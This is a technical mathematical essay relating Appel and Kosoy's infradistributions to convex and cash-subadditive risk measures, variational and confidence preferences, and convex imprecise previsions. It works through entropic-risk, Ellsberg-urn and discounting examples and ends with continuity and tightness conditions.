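Appel and Kosoy's duality theorem recovers the set H of a-measures from the lower expectation h. Write m = λμ for the measure part of an a-measure. With their signs rearranged, the theorem says that (m, b) belongs to H exactly when

b ≥ sup (h(f) − m(f)) over all payoffs f.

The right-hand side is the formula for the minimal penalty, except that the total mass λ of m need not be 1. H is therefore the region on and above the graph of a convex conjugate, and its minimal points form that graph.

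Now suppose that h(c) = c for every constant c. If f is the constant payoff c, then h(f) − m(f) = c(1 − λ). If λ is not 1, we can make this difference as large as we like by choosing a large positive or negative c, so no finite b satisfies the inequality. Every minimal point therefore has λ = 1, and the minimal point over μ has b = α_min(μ).

Appel and Kosoy call an infradistribution with this property C-additive. They prove that if h(c) = c for every constant c, then h(f + c) = h(f) + c for every payoff f. This holds because adding c to f raises every value μ(f) + b by exactly c, so their minimum also rises by c.

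Conversely, let ρ be a convex risk measure on a finite space with ρ(0) = 0. Then h = −ρ is concave, with h(0) = 0 and h(1) = 1, and it meets the other conditions for an infradistribution for the same reasons as in the coherent case. So on a finite space, the C-additive infradistributions are exactly the functionals −ρ, where ρ is a convex risk measure with ρ(0) = 0. The condition ρ(0) = 0 means that the smallest penalty is zero, which matches the requirement that some a-measure in H has b = 0.

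Both duality theorems also come from the Fenchel–Moreau theorem in convex analysis, by which a convex function with a mild continuity property is the conjugate of its own conjugate. *On the penalty function and on continuity properties of risk measures* (Frittelli and Rosazza Gianin, 2010) derives the representation of convex risk measures from this theorem and also states a concave version, which has the same sign as h.

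C-additivity matters to Appel and Kosoy mainly because they build beliefs in stages. Suppose an agent has a belief about x and, for each x, a belief about y. If a payoff depends only on x, each belief about y is applied to a constant. If the beliefs about y leave these constants unchanged, the combined belief agrees with the original one about x. Otherwise, adding the second stage can change the agent's belief about x.

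### The entropic risk measure

Suppose a supervisor has a reference distribution P and accepts a payoff f if E[exp(−θf)] ≤ 1, where E is the expectation under P and θ > 0 sets the degree of caution. Adding cash m multiplies this expectation by exp(−θm), so the smallest sufficient amount is (1/θ) log E[exp(−θf)]. This is the entropic risk measure, and its lower expectation is

h(f) = −(1/θ) log E[exp(−θf)].

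Föllmer and Schied work out the case θ = 1, and Föllmer and Knispel cover general θ in *Convex Risk Measures*. A person with the utility function 1 − exp(−θx) and the distribution P is indifferent between f and the sure amount h(f). According to Föllmer and Knispel, Bruno de Finetti showed that expected utility with a strictly increasing, continuous utility function gives a cash-additive valuation only for this exponential utility and in the limiting case of plain expected value.

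If a ticket pays 1 when a fair coin lands heads and 0 otherwise, then for θ = 1

h(f) = −log((1 + e⁻¹)/2) ≈ 0.380.

Someone who has sold the ticket needs capital of log((1 + e)/2) ≈ 0.620. After selling ten tickets on the same toss they need about 9.307, which is 15 times as much.

The penalty is relative entropy divided by θ. The relative entropy D(μ, P) is the average, under μ, of the logarithm of each outcome's probability under μ divided by its probability under P. It is zero when μ = P and positive otherwise. For a given payoff f, let μ_f be the distribution that multiplies each probability in P by exp(−θf) and rescales the results to add up to 1. Writing out the logarithms gives, for every μ,

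μ(f) + D(μ, P)/θ = h(f) + D(μ, μ_f)/θ.

The last term is never negative and is zero when μ = μ_f, so the smallest value of the left-hand side is h(f), which proves the representation. The same identity shows that h(f) − μ(f) is at most D(μ, P)/θ. We can reach this bound by choosing f so that μ_f = μ, or get as close to it as we like if μ gives some outcome probability zero. So D(μ, P)/θ is also the minimal penalty.

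For the coin, the infradistribution has one minimal point for each probability of heads. All of them have λ = 1, and only the one for the fair coin has b = 0. The table shows five of these points for θ = 1.

| Probability of heads | Constant b | Value of a ticket that pays 1 | Value of a ticket that pays 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0 | 0.500 | 5.000 |
| 0.4 | 0.020 | 0.420 | 4.020 |
| 0.269 | 0.111 | 0.380 | 2.800 |
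| 0.1 | 0.368 | 0.468 | 1.368 |
| 0 | 0.693 | 0.693 | 0.693 |

For a ticket that pays 1, the worst case is a probability of heads of about 0.269. Lower probabilities reduce the expected payoff but raise the constant by more. For a ticket that pays 10, tails is almost certain in the worst case, and the ticket is worth about 0.693. A homogeneous valuation would give 3.80.

Frittelli and Rosazza Gianin interpret these constants another way. Suppose a trader can buy or sell any payoff at its expected value under μ. The penalty on μ is then the most the trader can gain, as measured by h. If the ticket that pays 1 costs 0.269, a trader who values it at 0.380 gains 0.111 by buying one, and would gain less with any other number of tickets.

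As θ approaches zero, h(f) approaches the expected value, which is 0.5 for the ticket, and as θ grows without limit, h(f) approaches the worst payoff, which is zero. Both limits are crisp, but the infradistributions for finite positive θ are not. On an unbounded space such as the real line, the entropic measure can violate the compact almost-support condition.

Föllmer and Knispel also describe a coherent version, which takes the worst expected loss over all distributions with relative entropy at most c and subtracts no penalty. With c = 0.111, the coherent version values a single ticket at 0.269. For a portfolio of 100 tickets on separate, independent coins, it values each ticket at about 0.476, and this value approaches 0.5 as the portfolio grows. The entropic measure with θ = 1 values each ticket at 0.380 regardless of the portfolio's size.

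Relative entropy adds up over independent coins. Under the entropic measure, each coin whose probability of heads moves to 0.269 adds 0.111 to the penalty, so the trade-off is the same for every coin. The coherent version spreads a total of 0.111 over all 100 coins, so each can move only slightly away from fair.

### Combining penalties

Föllmer and Schied show that when a bank has two supervisors, taking the smaller of their two penalties on each distribution gives a penalty function that represents the larger of their two capital requirements. This may not be the minimal penalty function, which is always convex, because the minimum of two convex functions need not be convex. The infimum of two infradistributions needs a convex hull for the same reason.

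For crisp infradistributions, the supremum gave the same result as the best division of a risk between two parties. The two operations differ once penalties can take values other than zero and infinity, as the following calculation from the definitions shows.

The supremum corresponds to the intersection H₁ ∩ H₂. An a-measure (μ, b) belongs to both sets only if b is at least as large as both penalties, so the penalty of the supremum is the larger of α₁(μ) and α₂(μ). To find the penalty when two parties divide a risk, we can maximize h₁(f₁) + h₂(f₂) − μ(f₁ + f₂) over f₁ and f₂ separately, which gives α₁(μ) + α₂(μ). The larger of two penalties equals their sum when each is either zero or infinite, but not in general.

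For example, the supremum of the entropic infradistribution with itself is the same infradistribution, which values the ticket at 0.380. Two people who each use this valuation can do better by sharing the ticket equally, because each half is worth 0.219 to its owner, or 0.438 in total. Sharing doubles the penalty, which has the same effect as halving θ.

### Variational preferences

Maccheroni, Marinacci and Rustichini (2006), in *Ambiguity aversion, robustness, and the variational representation of preferences*, arrived at the same class of functionals from economics. They characterize people who rank uncertain prospects by

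min (μ(u(f)) + c(μ)) over all probability distributions μ.

The utility function u describes the person's attitude to risk, and the ambiguity index c describes their attitude to not knowing the probabilities. The index is convex with a minimum of zero, like the minimal penalty of a convex risk measure with ρ(0) = 0. A 2004 working paper, *Variational representation of preferences under ambiguity*, already has the same formula.

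If payoffs are measured in utility, the formula is a C-additive infradistribution. Föllmer and Knispel write the person's valuation as −ρ(u(f)) for a convex risk measure ρ. Maximizing this valuation therefore means minimizing ρ(u(f)). *Optimal hedging with variational preferences under convex risk measures* (2024) uses this equivalence to study hedging.

These preferences satisfy a weaker axiom than Gilboa and Schmeidler's certainty independence. When a person mixes two prospects with the same sure amount in fixed proportions, the weaker axiom says only that replacing that sure amount with another doesn't change the ranking of the mixtures. For payoffs in units of utility, this gives

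h(af + (1 − a)c) = h(af) + (1 − a)c for a between 0 and 1.

Certainty independence would also let us take the factor a out of h(af), so h would be homogeneous. The weaker axiom makes h cash-additive but not necessarily homogeneous, like a convex risk measure.

The class includes Gilboa and Schmeidler's maxmin expected utility, where the ambiguity index takes only the values zero and infinity. It also includes multiplier preferences, which Lars Hansen and Thomas Sargent introduced for people who distrust their own model and which economists widely use in macroeconomics and finance. The ambiguity index of multiplier preferences is a multiple of relative entropy, so these preferences apply the entropic h to utilities. Strzalecki gave axioms for them and showed how to measure their parameters from a person's choices.

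Actuaries had used functionals of this kind even earlier. Föllmer and Knispel note that convex risk measures appear, up to a change of sign, in Deprez and Gerber's convex rules for setting insurance premiums, though without the representation by penalties.

### Convex imprecise previsions

In 2003, Pelessoni and Vicig extended Walley's theory of imprecise probability beyond crisp infradistributions, to buying prices that don't scale with the size of a gamble. Liquidity risk was one of their reasons too. Appel and Kosoy's later remark that imprecise probability didn't seem to have gone that far fits Walley's 1991 book, which they cite, but not this extension.

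The entropic prices for the coin violate Walley's coherence. At these prices, someone will pay up to 0.380 for a ticket that pays 1 on heads, and up to 0.693 for a ticket that pays 10. Under Walley's coherence, a person who will pay a given price for one ticket should pay the same price for each of any number of tickets. Ten small tickets would cost 3.80 and pay the same as the large one, so the person should be willing to pay at least 3.80 for the large ticket, and 0.693 is too low.

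Pelessoni and Vicig remove this implication by limiting which combinations of gambles may count against a stated price. To show that a gamble's price is too low, one may combine other gambles at their stated prices, but their stakes can't add up to more than the stake on the original gamble. Using ten small tickets against one large ticket breaks this limit. Pelessoni and Vicig call a set of prices a convex lower prevision if it passes this weaker test and gives the zero gamble a price of zero.

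When every bounded gamble has a price, their definition is equivalent to monotonicity, concavity and cash-additivity, together with h(0) = 0. Their generalized envelope theorem then gives

h(f) = min (μ(f) + α(μ)), where the smallest α(μ) is zero,

over a set of linear expectations μ. Walley's coherent lower previsions are those that have such a representation with every α(μ) equal to zero. Pelessoni and Vicig explicitly connect their theory to the convex risk measures of Föllmer and Schied.

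They also cover a person who has stated prices for only a few gambles. For any other gamble, their "convex natural extension" gives the lowest price consistent with the stated ones. Given the prices 0.380 and 0.693, for example, a ticket that pays 5 on heads must be worth at least 0.519. This is the value of a mixture with weight 5/9 on the small ticket and 4/9 on the large one, which also pays 5 on heads.

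A convex lower prevision defined for every payoff on a finite space is therefore exactly a C-additive infradistribution, and its minimal penalties are the constants b. So Appel and Kosoy's remark was wrong about infradistributions with λ = 1, which already had a definition and a representation theorem in imprecise probability 17 years earlier. It could still be right about those with other values of λ, because Pelessoni and Vicig's lower previsions are always cash-additive.

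## Which infradistributions fall outside the standard theory of risk measures?

Coherent and convex risk measures are cash-additive, so they match only infradistributions whose minimal points all have λ = 1. A simple infradistribution outside this class is

h(f) = min(μ(f), 1).

Its evaluators are the distribution μ and an a-measure with λ = 0 and b = 1, which gives every payoff the value 1. If μ is a fair coin, a ticket that pays 1 on heads is worth 0.5. Adding a guaranteed payment of 1 to the ticket raises its average payoff to 1.5 but raises its value only to 1.

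Financial mathematicians also had a reason to give up cash-additivity, and it came from interest rates.

### Reserves today, payments later

A bank sets aside capital today for payments due later. Under cash-additivity, a sure gain of 1 at the later date reduces today's reserve by exactly 1, as if money kept its value over time. The usual remedy is to convert the position into today's money first. *Beyond cash-additive risk measures* (2012) recounts that Delbaen worked without an interest rate and remarked that "discounting" would easily reduce the general case to the case without one.

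El Karoui and Ravanelli (2007), in *Cash Sub-additive Risk Measures and Interest Rate Ambiguity*, object that this assumes discounting adds no risk of its own. If the interest rate is uncertain, the discounted position mixes two risks that a bank hedges on different markets. If nobody can even give the rate a probability distribution, there is no single discounted position to assess. They therefore apply the risk measure R directly to the future position and let it give the reserve in today's money. R is still convex, and better positions still need no more capital, but cash-additivity becomes an inequality:

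R(f + m) ≥ R(f) − m for every m ≥ 0.

A later payment of m reduces today's reserve by at most m. For the lower expectation h = −R, this means h(f + m) ≤ h(f) + m.

One of their examples is a regulator who knows only that 1 at the later date is worth between d_L and d_H today, and who assumes the worst by discounting gains by d_L and losses by d_H. If d_L is 0.9 and d_H is 0.97, a position that gains or loses 100 on a fair coin flip is worth 0.5 × 90 − 0.5 × 97 = −3.5, so it needs a reserve of 3.5 although its expected payoff is zero. With a sure 100 added at the later date, the position pays 200 or nothing and is worth 90, so the sure 100 raises its value by 93.5.

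Another cash-subadditive risk measure involves no uncertainty about interest rates. Robert Jarrow proposed measuring a firm's insolvency risk by the price of insurance that pays the amount by which the firm's assets, f, fall below zero. If the interest rate is zero, this price is the expected value of max(−f, 0), which doesn't depend on the size of the firm's gains.

### Missing mass as an extra state

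In the regulator's example, the worst case gives heads a weight of 0.5 × 0.9 = 0.45 and tails a weight of 0.5 × 0.97 = 0.485. The weights add up to 0.935 instead of 1. El Karoui and Ravanelli call such an object a sub-probability measure, and they prove that every cash-subadditive risk measure has the form

R(f) = sup (λμ(−f) − α(λμ)),

where μ is a probability distribution, λ lies between 0 and 1, and α is a penalty function. Reversing the sign gives

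h(f) = inf (λμ(f) + α(λμ)).

This is a minimum over a-measures with λ ≤ 1, and the penalty is the constant b. When R(0) = 0, the minimal penalty is nonnegative, like b.

They could have proved this with convex duality, but they chose a construction with a financial meaning. They add one state to the outcome space, in which the other party to the contract defaults. A position on the larger space is a pair (f, x), which pays f if there is no default and x if there is. In terms of lower expectations, they define

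ĥ(f, x) = h(f − x) + x.

Adding c to both f and x leaves f − x unchanged and raises ĥ by c, so ĥ is cash-additive. ĥ also never decreases as x rises, because raising x by m adds m to the second term and, since h is cash-subadditive, lowers h(f − x) by at most m. The negative of ĥ is therefore an ordinary convex risk measure, which can be represented by probability distributions and penalties. Setting x = 0 recovers h. Each distribution on the larger space then gives a sub-probability measure on the original one, and the missing mass is the probability of default. In the regulator's worst case this probability is 0.065.

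For h(f) = min(μ(f), 1), the formula gives ĥ(f, x) = min(μ(f), x + 1). The term μ(f) is the scenario with no default and no penalty, and x + 1 is the scenario where default is certain and the penalty is 1.

Missing mass can also represent a discount factor. El Karoui and Ravanelli show that, if there is no limit on the capital that R can release, R is the worst case over discount factors between 0 and 1, with a separate convex risk measure for each factor. In *Risk assessment for uncertain cash flows*, Acciaio, Föllmer and Penner (2012) study payments spread over time and separate ambiguity about the model from ambiguity about discounting.

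When Appel and Kosoy combine beliefs in stages, they also add a point to the outcome space, and they store the constant b as its weight. This point has payoff 1, so it contributes b to the value. The default state instead has weight 1 − λ and payoff 0, and the penalty is a separate term.

The missing mass also has a different meaning for the agent than in the financial reading. In the coin toss with COPY and REVERSE HEADS, both a-measures had λ = 0.5 before normalisation. The missing half is the probability of tails, whereas in the financial reading it would be the probability of default.

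### Minimal points with λ at most 1

Appel and Kosoy call an infradistribution 1-Lipschitz if it meets the Lipschitz condition with L = 1, and they prove that this holds exactly when every minimal point has λ ≤ 1. This condition is equivalent to cash-subadditivity. If h is 1-Lipschitz, adding a constant m ≥ 0 to a function raises its value under h by at most m, and the converse follows by the argument that gave L = 1 for coherent measures.

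On a finite space, every 1-Lipschitz infradistribution is therefore a cash-subadditive risk measure with the sign reversed. The converse fails because infradistributions must satisfy h(1) = 1. The regulator in the example values a sure payoff of 1 at 0.9, and Jarrow's measure values it at 0.

Normalisation prevents a 1-Lipschitz infradistribution h from applying an interest rate to sure amounts of 1 or less. Since h(0) = 0, h(1) = 1 and h(c) cannot rise faster than c, h(c) = c for every sure amount c between 0 and 1. Below 0, concavity requires h(c) to rise at least as fast as it does between 0 and 1, and cash-subadditivity prevents it from rising faster, so h(c) = c there too. Only sure amounts above 1 can be worth less than their face value, as with min(μ(f), 1), where a sure 2 is worth 1.

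### What the condition h(1) = 1 does

For a standard risk measure, cash-additivity gives ρ(c) = ρ(0) − c. Setting ρ(0) = 0 therefore gives every sure amount its face value, and a second condition fixing ρ(1) would be redundant. For a cash-subadditive risk measure R, setting R(0) = 0 doesn't determine R(1), but fixing R(1) would discard information, because −R(1) is today's price of a sure 1 later. El Karoui and Ravanelli call R normalised when R(0) = 0, but their basic definition doesn't require this.

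The values of an infradistribution don't have to be in a currency. Multiplying h by a positive number doesn't change which payoffs an agent prefers, so requiring h(1) = 1 only fixes the unit, provided that a sure 1 is worth more than nothing. Appel and Kosoy took this condition from an earlier version of their theory, in which payoffs range from 0, the worst possible, to 1, the best. They acknowledged that the choice became more arbitrary when they allowed all bounded payoffs, and they mention requiring h(−1) = −1 as one alternative.

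This choice of unit can turn a cash-subadditive functional into a cash-superadditive one. The regulator's measures have total masses between 0.9 and 0.97. Dividing by h(1) = 0.9 gives an infradistribution with masses between 1 and about 1.078. Adding a sure amount m ≥ 0 to a payoff then raises its expectation under every measure by at least m, so the rescaled h satisfies h(f + m) ≥ h(f) + m and is cash-superadditive. Dividing by 0.97 instead, so that h(−1) = −1, keeps all the masses at or below 1.

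### Homogeneous infradistributions and confidence preferences

The rescaled regulator is a homogeneous infradistribution. All homogeneous infradistributions have b = 0 and λ ≥ 1 at every minimal point, so they are cash-superadditive.

Economists had a model of this form. Chateauneuf and Faro (2008), in *Ambiguity through Confidence Functions*, found it unreasonable that a person with several candidate distributions should have the same confidence in all of them. Their confidence function φ gives each distribution p a number between 0 and 1, and at least one distribution gets 1. The person discards distributions with confidence below a threshold α₀ > 0 and values a prospect at

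min p(f)/φ(p) over the remaining distributions,

where f gives its payoffs in utility. Dividing by a low confidence raises the expected value, so a doubtful distribution is less likely to be the worst case. In the language of a-measures, λ = 1/φ(p) and b = 0.

One of their examples uses Daniel Ellsberg's urn, which contains red and black balls in unknown proportions. If β is the probability of red, the confidence in β is 4β(1 − β), which is highest at β = 0.5. A confidence threshold of 0.75 limits β to between 0.25 and 0.75. A bet that pays 1 on red is worth 0.25/0.75 = 1/3. This is less than the 0.5 it would be worth with a known fair urn, but more than the 0.25 it would be worth to someone with the same range and equal confidence throughout. Adding a sure 1 to the bet moves the worst case to β ≈ 0.414 and raises the value to about 1.457, a gain of about 1.124.

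The sure amount is worth more than 1 because it makes the person less sensitive to the ambiguity. Chateauneuf and Faro wanted to allow this attraction to certainty, which Gilboa and Schmeidler's certainty independence rules out. They also limit it so that a sure m adds at most m/α₀, which is the Lipschitz condition with L = 1/α₀.

Confidence preferences satisfy the same conditions as homogeneous infradistributions (monotonicity, superadditivity, homogeneity, a value of 1 for a sure 1, and a Lipschitz bound), but Chateauneuf and Faro assume a worst consequence with utility 0, so all their payoffs are non-negative. Restricting any homogeneous infradistribution to non-negative payoffs gives a functional of their kind. Their formula also defines a homogeneous infradistribution when extended to negative payoffs, though different confidence functions can give the same values for gains but different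 values for losses.

Suppose a person uses every distribution that gives the first of two outcomes a probability between 0.4 and 0.6, all with full confidence. Chateauneuf and Faro calculate that this person could also give the distribution with probability 0.2 on the first outcome a confidence of up to 0.5 without changing any choice. At confidence 0.5, the corresponding measure has weights 0.2/0.5 = 0.4 and 0.8/0.5 = 1.6. For gains, it never gives a lower value than the weights 0.4 and 0.6, which the person already uses. For a loss of 1 on the second outcome, it gives −1.6, while the original set gives −0.6 at worst. So the two models coincide for non-negative payoffs, which include all the payoffs in Appel and Kosoy's earlier version. For losses, an infradistribution contains more information.

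Chateauneuf and Faro's *On the Confidence Preferences Model* (2011) explains where the figure of 0.5 comes from. Someone certain that the probability is 0.4 could give the probability 0.2 a confidence of 0.2/0.4 = 0.5, the lowest ratio between the two distributions over all events. For someone with a set of distributions, the highest harmless confidence is the largest of these lowest ratios over the set. It has the same role as the minimal penalty of a convex risk measure, with a ratio in place of a difference.

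Fabbri, Principi and Stanca (2024), in *Absolute and Relative Ambiguity Attitudes*, prove that cash-superadditivity characterises decreasing absolute ambiguity aversion, which means that people tolerate ambiguity better when they are better off overall. The result assumes that the functional gives each prospect its certainty equivalent, the sure amount that the person finds equally good. Homogeneous infradistributions satisfy this condition for non-negative payoffs, because h(c) = ch(1) = c. Cerreia-Vioglio, Maccheroni and Marinacci (2022), in *Ambiguity aversion and wealth effects*, define a similar attitude by changes in wealth, whereas an infradistribution takes payoffs already measured in utility.

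Some experimental evidence supports leaving the cash-additive class in this direction. According to Fabbri and colleagues, Aurélien Baillon and Laetitia Placido found constant absolute ambiguity aversion in roughly 40 per cent of subjects and decreasing aversion in another 40 per cent. Convex risk measures describe the subjects with constant aversion but not those with decreasing aversion.

### Cohomogeneous infradistributions

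A cohomogeneous infradistribution scales around the payoff 1 instead of around 0:

h(1 + af) = 1 − a + ah(1 + f) for every a ≥ 0.

Appel and Kosoy prove that cohomogeneity is equivalent to λ + b = 1 at every minimal point. They read such a point as a probability λ that the experiment goes ahead with outcomes distributed according to μ, and a probability b that it never starts and the agent gets 1, which they call "Nirvana". Updating preserves homogeneity when the agent values the ruled-out outcomes at 0, and cohomogeneity when it values them at 1.

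Here the two extra points have the same weight, because 1 − λ = b. A cohomogeneous infradistribution is therefore a coherent lower expectation on a space with one more state, applied to positions that pay 1 in that state.

This class also corresponds to a class of risk measures on the original space. Let k(f) = h(1 + f) − 1, so that payoffs and values are both measured relative to 1. The definition then becomes k(af) = ak(f). Since b can't be negative, λ ≤ 1, so −k is a coherent cash-subadditive risk measure. The remaining condition, h(0) = 0, becomes k(−1) = −1.

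Jarrow's measure at zero interest satisfies all this, with k(f) equal to the expected value of min(f, 0). The corresponding infradistribution is

h(f) = the expected value of min(f, 1).

The functional μ(min(f, 1)) gives the expected payoff to a creditor of a firm that owes 1 and has assets worth f. The creditor gets only 1 even if the assets are worth more. This functional differs from min(μ(f), 1), which caps the average payoff instead of the payoff in each outcome, although both are cohomogeneous.

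The closest relative in decision theory is an extension that Chateauneuf and Faro suggest at the end of their paper. It divides by the confidence for utilities above a chosen reference consequence and multiplies by the confidence for utilities below it. If the reference is the best consequence, with payoff 1, every other payoff lies below it, so the value is 1 plus the minimum of φ(p)p(f − 1). This value is cohomogeneous, with λ = φ(p).

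With the best consequence as the reference and the confidence function from Ellsberg's urn, the bet on red is worth about 0.407. Subtracting a sure 1 from the bet lowers its value by 0.947, to −0.540. A sure 1 is therefore worth less than 1 here, whereas it was worth more than 1 with the worst consequence as the reference.

### Every infradistribution is a multiple of a cash-subadditive risk measure

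A general infradistribution can have some minimal points with λ above 1 and others with λ below 1. For example,

h(f) = min(2μ(f), 0.5μ(f) + 0.5)

has h(0) = 0 and h(1) = 1. A sure amount counts double when the average payoff is below 1/3 and half when it is above. This h is neither cash-subadditive nor cash-superadditive.

But every infradistribution has a Lipschitz constant L, and dividing h by L makes the constant 1. The function R = −h/L is then convex, gives better positions no higher a value, satisfies R(0) = 0 and is cash-subadditive. In the example L = 2, and

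h(f)/2 = min(μ(f), 0.25μ(f) + 0.25).

El Karoui and Ravanelli's construction turns this into two scenarios, one with no default and no penalty, and one with a 75 per cent chance of default and a penalty of 0.25.

Conversely, if R is a cash-subadditive risk measure on a finite space with R(0) = 0 and R(1) < 0, so that a sure 1 has some value, then h(f) = R(f)/R(1) satisfies every condition for an infradistribution. By the two definitions, then, the infradistributions on a finite space are exactly these risk measures with the sign reversed and rescaled so that a sure 1 has value 1.

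Appel and Kosoy can interpret a mass below 1 as some probability of never getting to the distribution, but they ask what a mass above 1 could mean. Dividing by L keeps the agent's preferences the same and leaves no mass above 1, so the first interpretation applies to every mass.

Later work in finance departs further from the standard theory than infradistributions do. Quasi-convexity, one way to express that diversification doesn't hurt, means that a mixture of two positions needs no more capital than the riskier of the two. For a cash-additive measure this implies convexity, because we can add cash to each position until both need no capital, mix them, and take the cash out again. This argument fails without cash-additivity, and mathematicians have studied cash-subadditive measures that are quasi-convex but not convex, and others that aren't even quasi-convex. They showed that a measure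 of the latter kind is still the lower envelope of a family of quasi-convex ones. Fabbri and colleagues likewise drop convexity for preferences, and represent them by a maximum over a set of pessimistic valuations. Infradistributions are concave by definition, so they stay within the class of 2007.

The table gives the correspondence on a finite space, with m ≥ 0 and a ≥ 0. The general conditions in the first row apply to every row.

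| Infra-Bayesian name | Condition on h | Minimal points | Finance (sign reversed) | Decision theory |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Infradistribution | monotone, concave, Lipschitz, h(0) = 0, h(1) = 1 | λ + b ≥ 1 | multiple of a cash-subadditive risk measure | uncertainty aversion with a concave valuation |
| 1-Lipschitz | h(f + m) ≤ h(f) + m | λ ≤ 1 | cash-subadditive, with R(1) = −1 | increasing absolute ambiguity aversion, for payoffs up to 1 |
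| Homogeneous | h(af) = ah(f) | b = 0, so λ ≥ 1 | multiple of a coherent cash-subadditive risk measure | confidence preferences, for payoffs of at least 0 |
| Cohomogeneous | h(1 + af) = 1 − a + ah(1 + f) | λ + b = 1 | coherent cash-subadditive, measured from 1 | confidence preferences with the best consequence as reference |
| C-additive | h(f + c) = h(f) + c | λ = 1 | convex, with ρ(0) = 0 | variational preferences |
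| Crisp | h(c + af) = c + ah(f) | λ = 1, b = 0 | coherent | maxmin expected utility |
| Sharp | h(f) = min of f over a set K | all distributions on K | worst case over K | maxmin over outcomes |

The second row also includes the C-additive and crisp classes, because constant absolute ambiguity aversion counts there as a borderline case of increasing aversion.

Sets of a-measures therefore had a precedent. Variational preferences use the constants b with λ fixed at 1, and confidence preferences use the scales λ with b fixed at 0. El Karoui and Ravanelli combined the two in 2007, thirteen years before Appel and Kosoy, and in one corollary they represent each evaluator by a number between 0 and 1, a probability distribution and a penalty. They point out that Cheridito and Kupper used a similar procedure in 2006 to break risk measures over several periods into single steps, and that these steps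 are cash-subadditive risk measures with the opposite sign. None of this work uses the penalty to store what an agent would have earned had events gone differently, which is the purpose of b in infra-Bayesianism.

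## Which continuity and compactness conditions differ?

With finitely many outcomes, the axioms for a coherent lower expectation are enough to produce a set of probability distributions. With infinitely many they are not. Suppose the outcome is a natural number n, and let

h(f) = lim inf f(n) as n → ∞,

the smallest number that f comes arbitrarily close to infinitely often. This h is monotone, cash-additive, homogeneous and superadditive. But no probability distribution gives every payoff an expected value of at least h(f). A payoff of 0 up to some number k and 1 beyond it has h(f) = 1, so the distribution would have to put all its probability beyond k. It would have to do this for every k, while under any ordinary distribution the probability beyond k tends to zero as k grows.

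*Representation of increasing convex functionals with countably additive measures* (Cheridito, Kupper and Tangpi, 2015) starts from the representation by finitely additive measures that the axioms give. Such a measure adds up correctly over finitely many disjoint events but may not over infinitely many. In the example, it gives each single number probability 0 and the set of all numbers probability 1.

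We can picture this as probability that has escaped to infinity. If we consider only convergent payoffs, each payoff f extends to a point ∞ added to the natural numbers, and h(f) is its value there. On this larger space, h is an ordinary distribution with all its mass at ∞. The only problem is that ∞ was not one of the original outcomes.

### Continuity from below and from above

The remedies are continuity conditions, which are easier to state for the upper expectation Ê(f) = −h(−f), where f is a loss. Ê is continuous from below if Ê(fₙ) rises to Ê(f) whenever the losses fₙ rise to f in every outcome. It is continuous from above if Ê(fₙ) falls to Ê(f) whenever the losses fₙ fall to f in every outcome. The change of sign swaps the two conditions, so Ê is continuous from above when h is continuous from below. In the example, a loss of −1 beyond k and 0 up to k rises to 0 everywhere as k grows,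 but its upper expectation stays at −1, so Ê is not continuous from below.

For a single linear expectation, continuity from above and continuity from below are equivalent because Ê(−f) = −Ê(f), and each is Daniell's classical condition for countable additivity. Cheridito and colleagues show that the two are not equivalent for convex functionals. If Ê is continuous from above, it is a maximum of penalized expectations over countably additive measures. If it is only a supremum of such expectations, it is still continuous from below.

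The worst case over the natural numbers, Ê(f) = sup f(n), is the supremum of the expected loss over all distributions, but it is not continuous from above. A loss that is 0 up to k and 1 beyond k falls to 0 at every point as k grows, while its worst case stays at 1. The supremum also need not be attained, since a loss of 1 − 1/n has a worst case of 1 but no distribution gives it an expected loss of 1.

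Delbaen's extension of coherent risk measures to general probability spaces used the Fatou property. It assumes a reference probability P and treats two payoffs as the same if they differ only on an event of probability zero. The property holds if, whenever payoffs fₙ with a common bound converge to f with probability one,

ρ(f) ≤ lim inf ρ(fₙ).

Under this property, the capital for a limiting position can't jump above the capital for the positions that approach it. Here it amounts to continuity from below of Ê. Nendel (2022), in *Lower semicontinuity of monotone functionals in the mixed topology on C_b*, recalls that for convex risk measures it is equivalent to a representation by countably additive measures. It also holds whenever ρ depends only on the distribution of the payoff under P and P has no atoms. The entropic measure and average value at risk for a normal distribution therefore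 both have it.

Infradistributions have no reference probability, so the closer comparison is Delbaen's *Convex Increasing Functionals on C_b(X) Spaces* (2022). It proves that continuity from below also suffices for bounded continuous payoffs on a Polish space X. The proof first embeds X in a compact space K, as in the example with ∞. The representing measures on K are countably additive, but they may put mass on the added points. Delbaen then takes continuous functions that stay at 1 on a compact set of added points and decrease to 0 at every outcome in X. Continuity from below implies that subtracting a large multiple of such a function from a loss makes no difference in the limit. It would make a difference if the representation needed the measures with mass on the added points, so measures concentrated on X are enough.

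In *G-Gaussian Processes under Sublinear Expectations and q-Brownian Motion in Quantum Mechanics*, Peng (2011) derives continuity from above rather than assuming it, at least for random vectors with finitely many components. He allows payoffs that grow like a power of |x|. If Ê(|x|) is finite, then by Markov's inequality no distribution in the set puts more than Ê(|x|)/N of its probability beyond distance N. With Ê(|x|) = 2, for example, at most 2 per cent lies beyond 100. Peng uses a version of this bound to verify Daniell's condition. Appel and Kosoy allow only bounded payoffs, which excludes |x|, so they can't use this bound and have to impose a separate condition, compact almost-support.

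### Three equivalent conditions for credal sets

For a credal set C on a Polish space, compact almost-support, tightness and continuity from above of Ê are equivalent. The proof below combines the definitions with a lemma of Delbaen's.

C is tight if for every ε > 0 there is a compact set K such that every distribution in C puts at most ε of its probability outside K. If C is tight and two payoffs agree on K and differ by at most d elsewhere, their expected values differ by at most εd under every distribution in C. Their minimum expected values over C therefore also differ by at most εd, which is the condition called compact almost-support. Conversely, compact almost-support implies tightness. A payoff that is 0 on K and between −1 and 0 elsewhere agrees with the zero payoff on K, so by compact almost-support its minimum expected value is at least −ε. Letting this payoff approach −1 everywhere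 outside K shows that no distribution in C puts more than ε of its probability there.

Tightness implies continuity from above. Suppose bounded continuous losses fₙ decrease to 0 at every point. For any ε > 0, tightness gives a compact set K whose complement has probability at most ε under every measure in the representing set. By Dini's theorem, continuous functions that decrease to 0 at every point of a compact set do so uniformly, so fₙ is below ε on all of K once n is large. Outcomes outside K add at most ε times the supremum of f₁, so Ê(fₙ) tends to 0. If the losses decrease to another continuous function f, the same argument shows that Ê(fₙ − f) tends to 0, and by subadditivity Ê(fₙ) tends to Ê(f).

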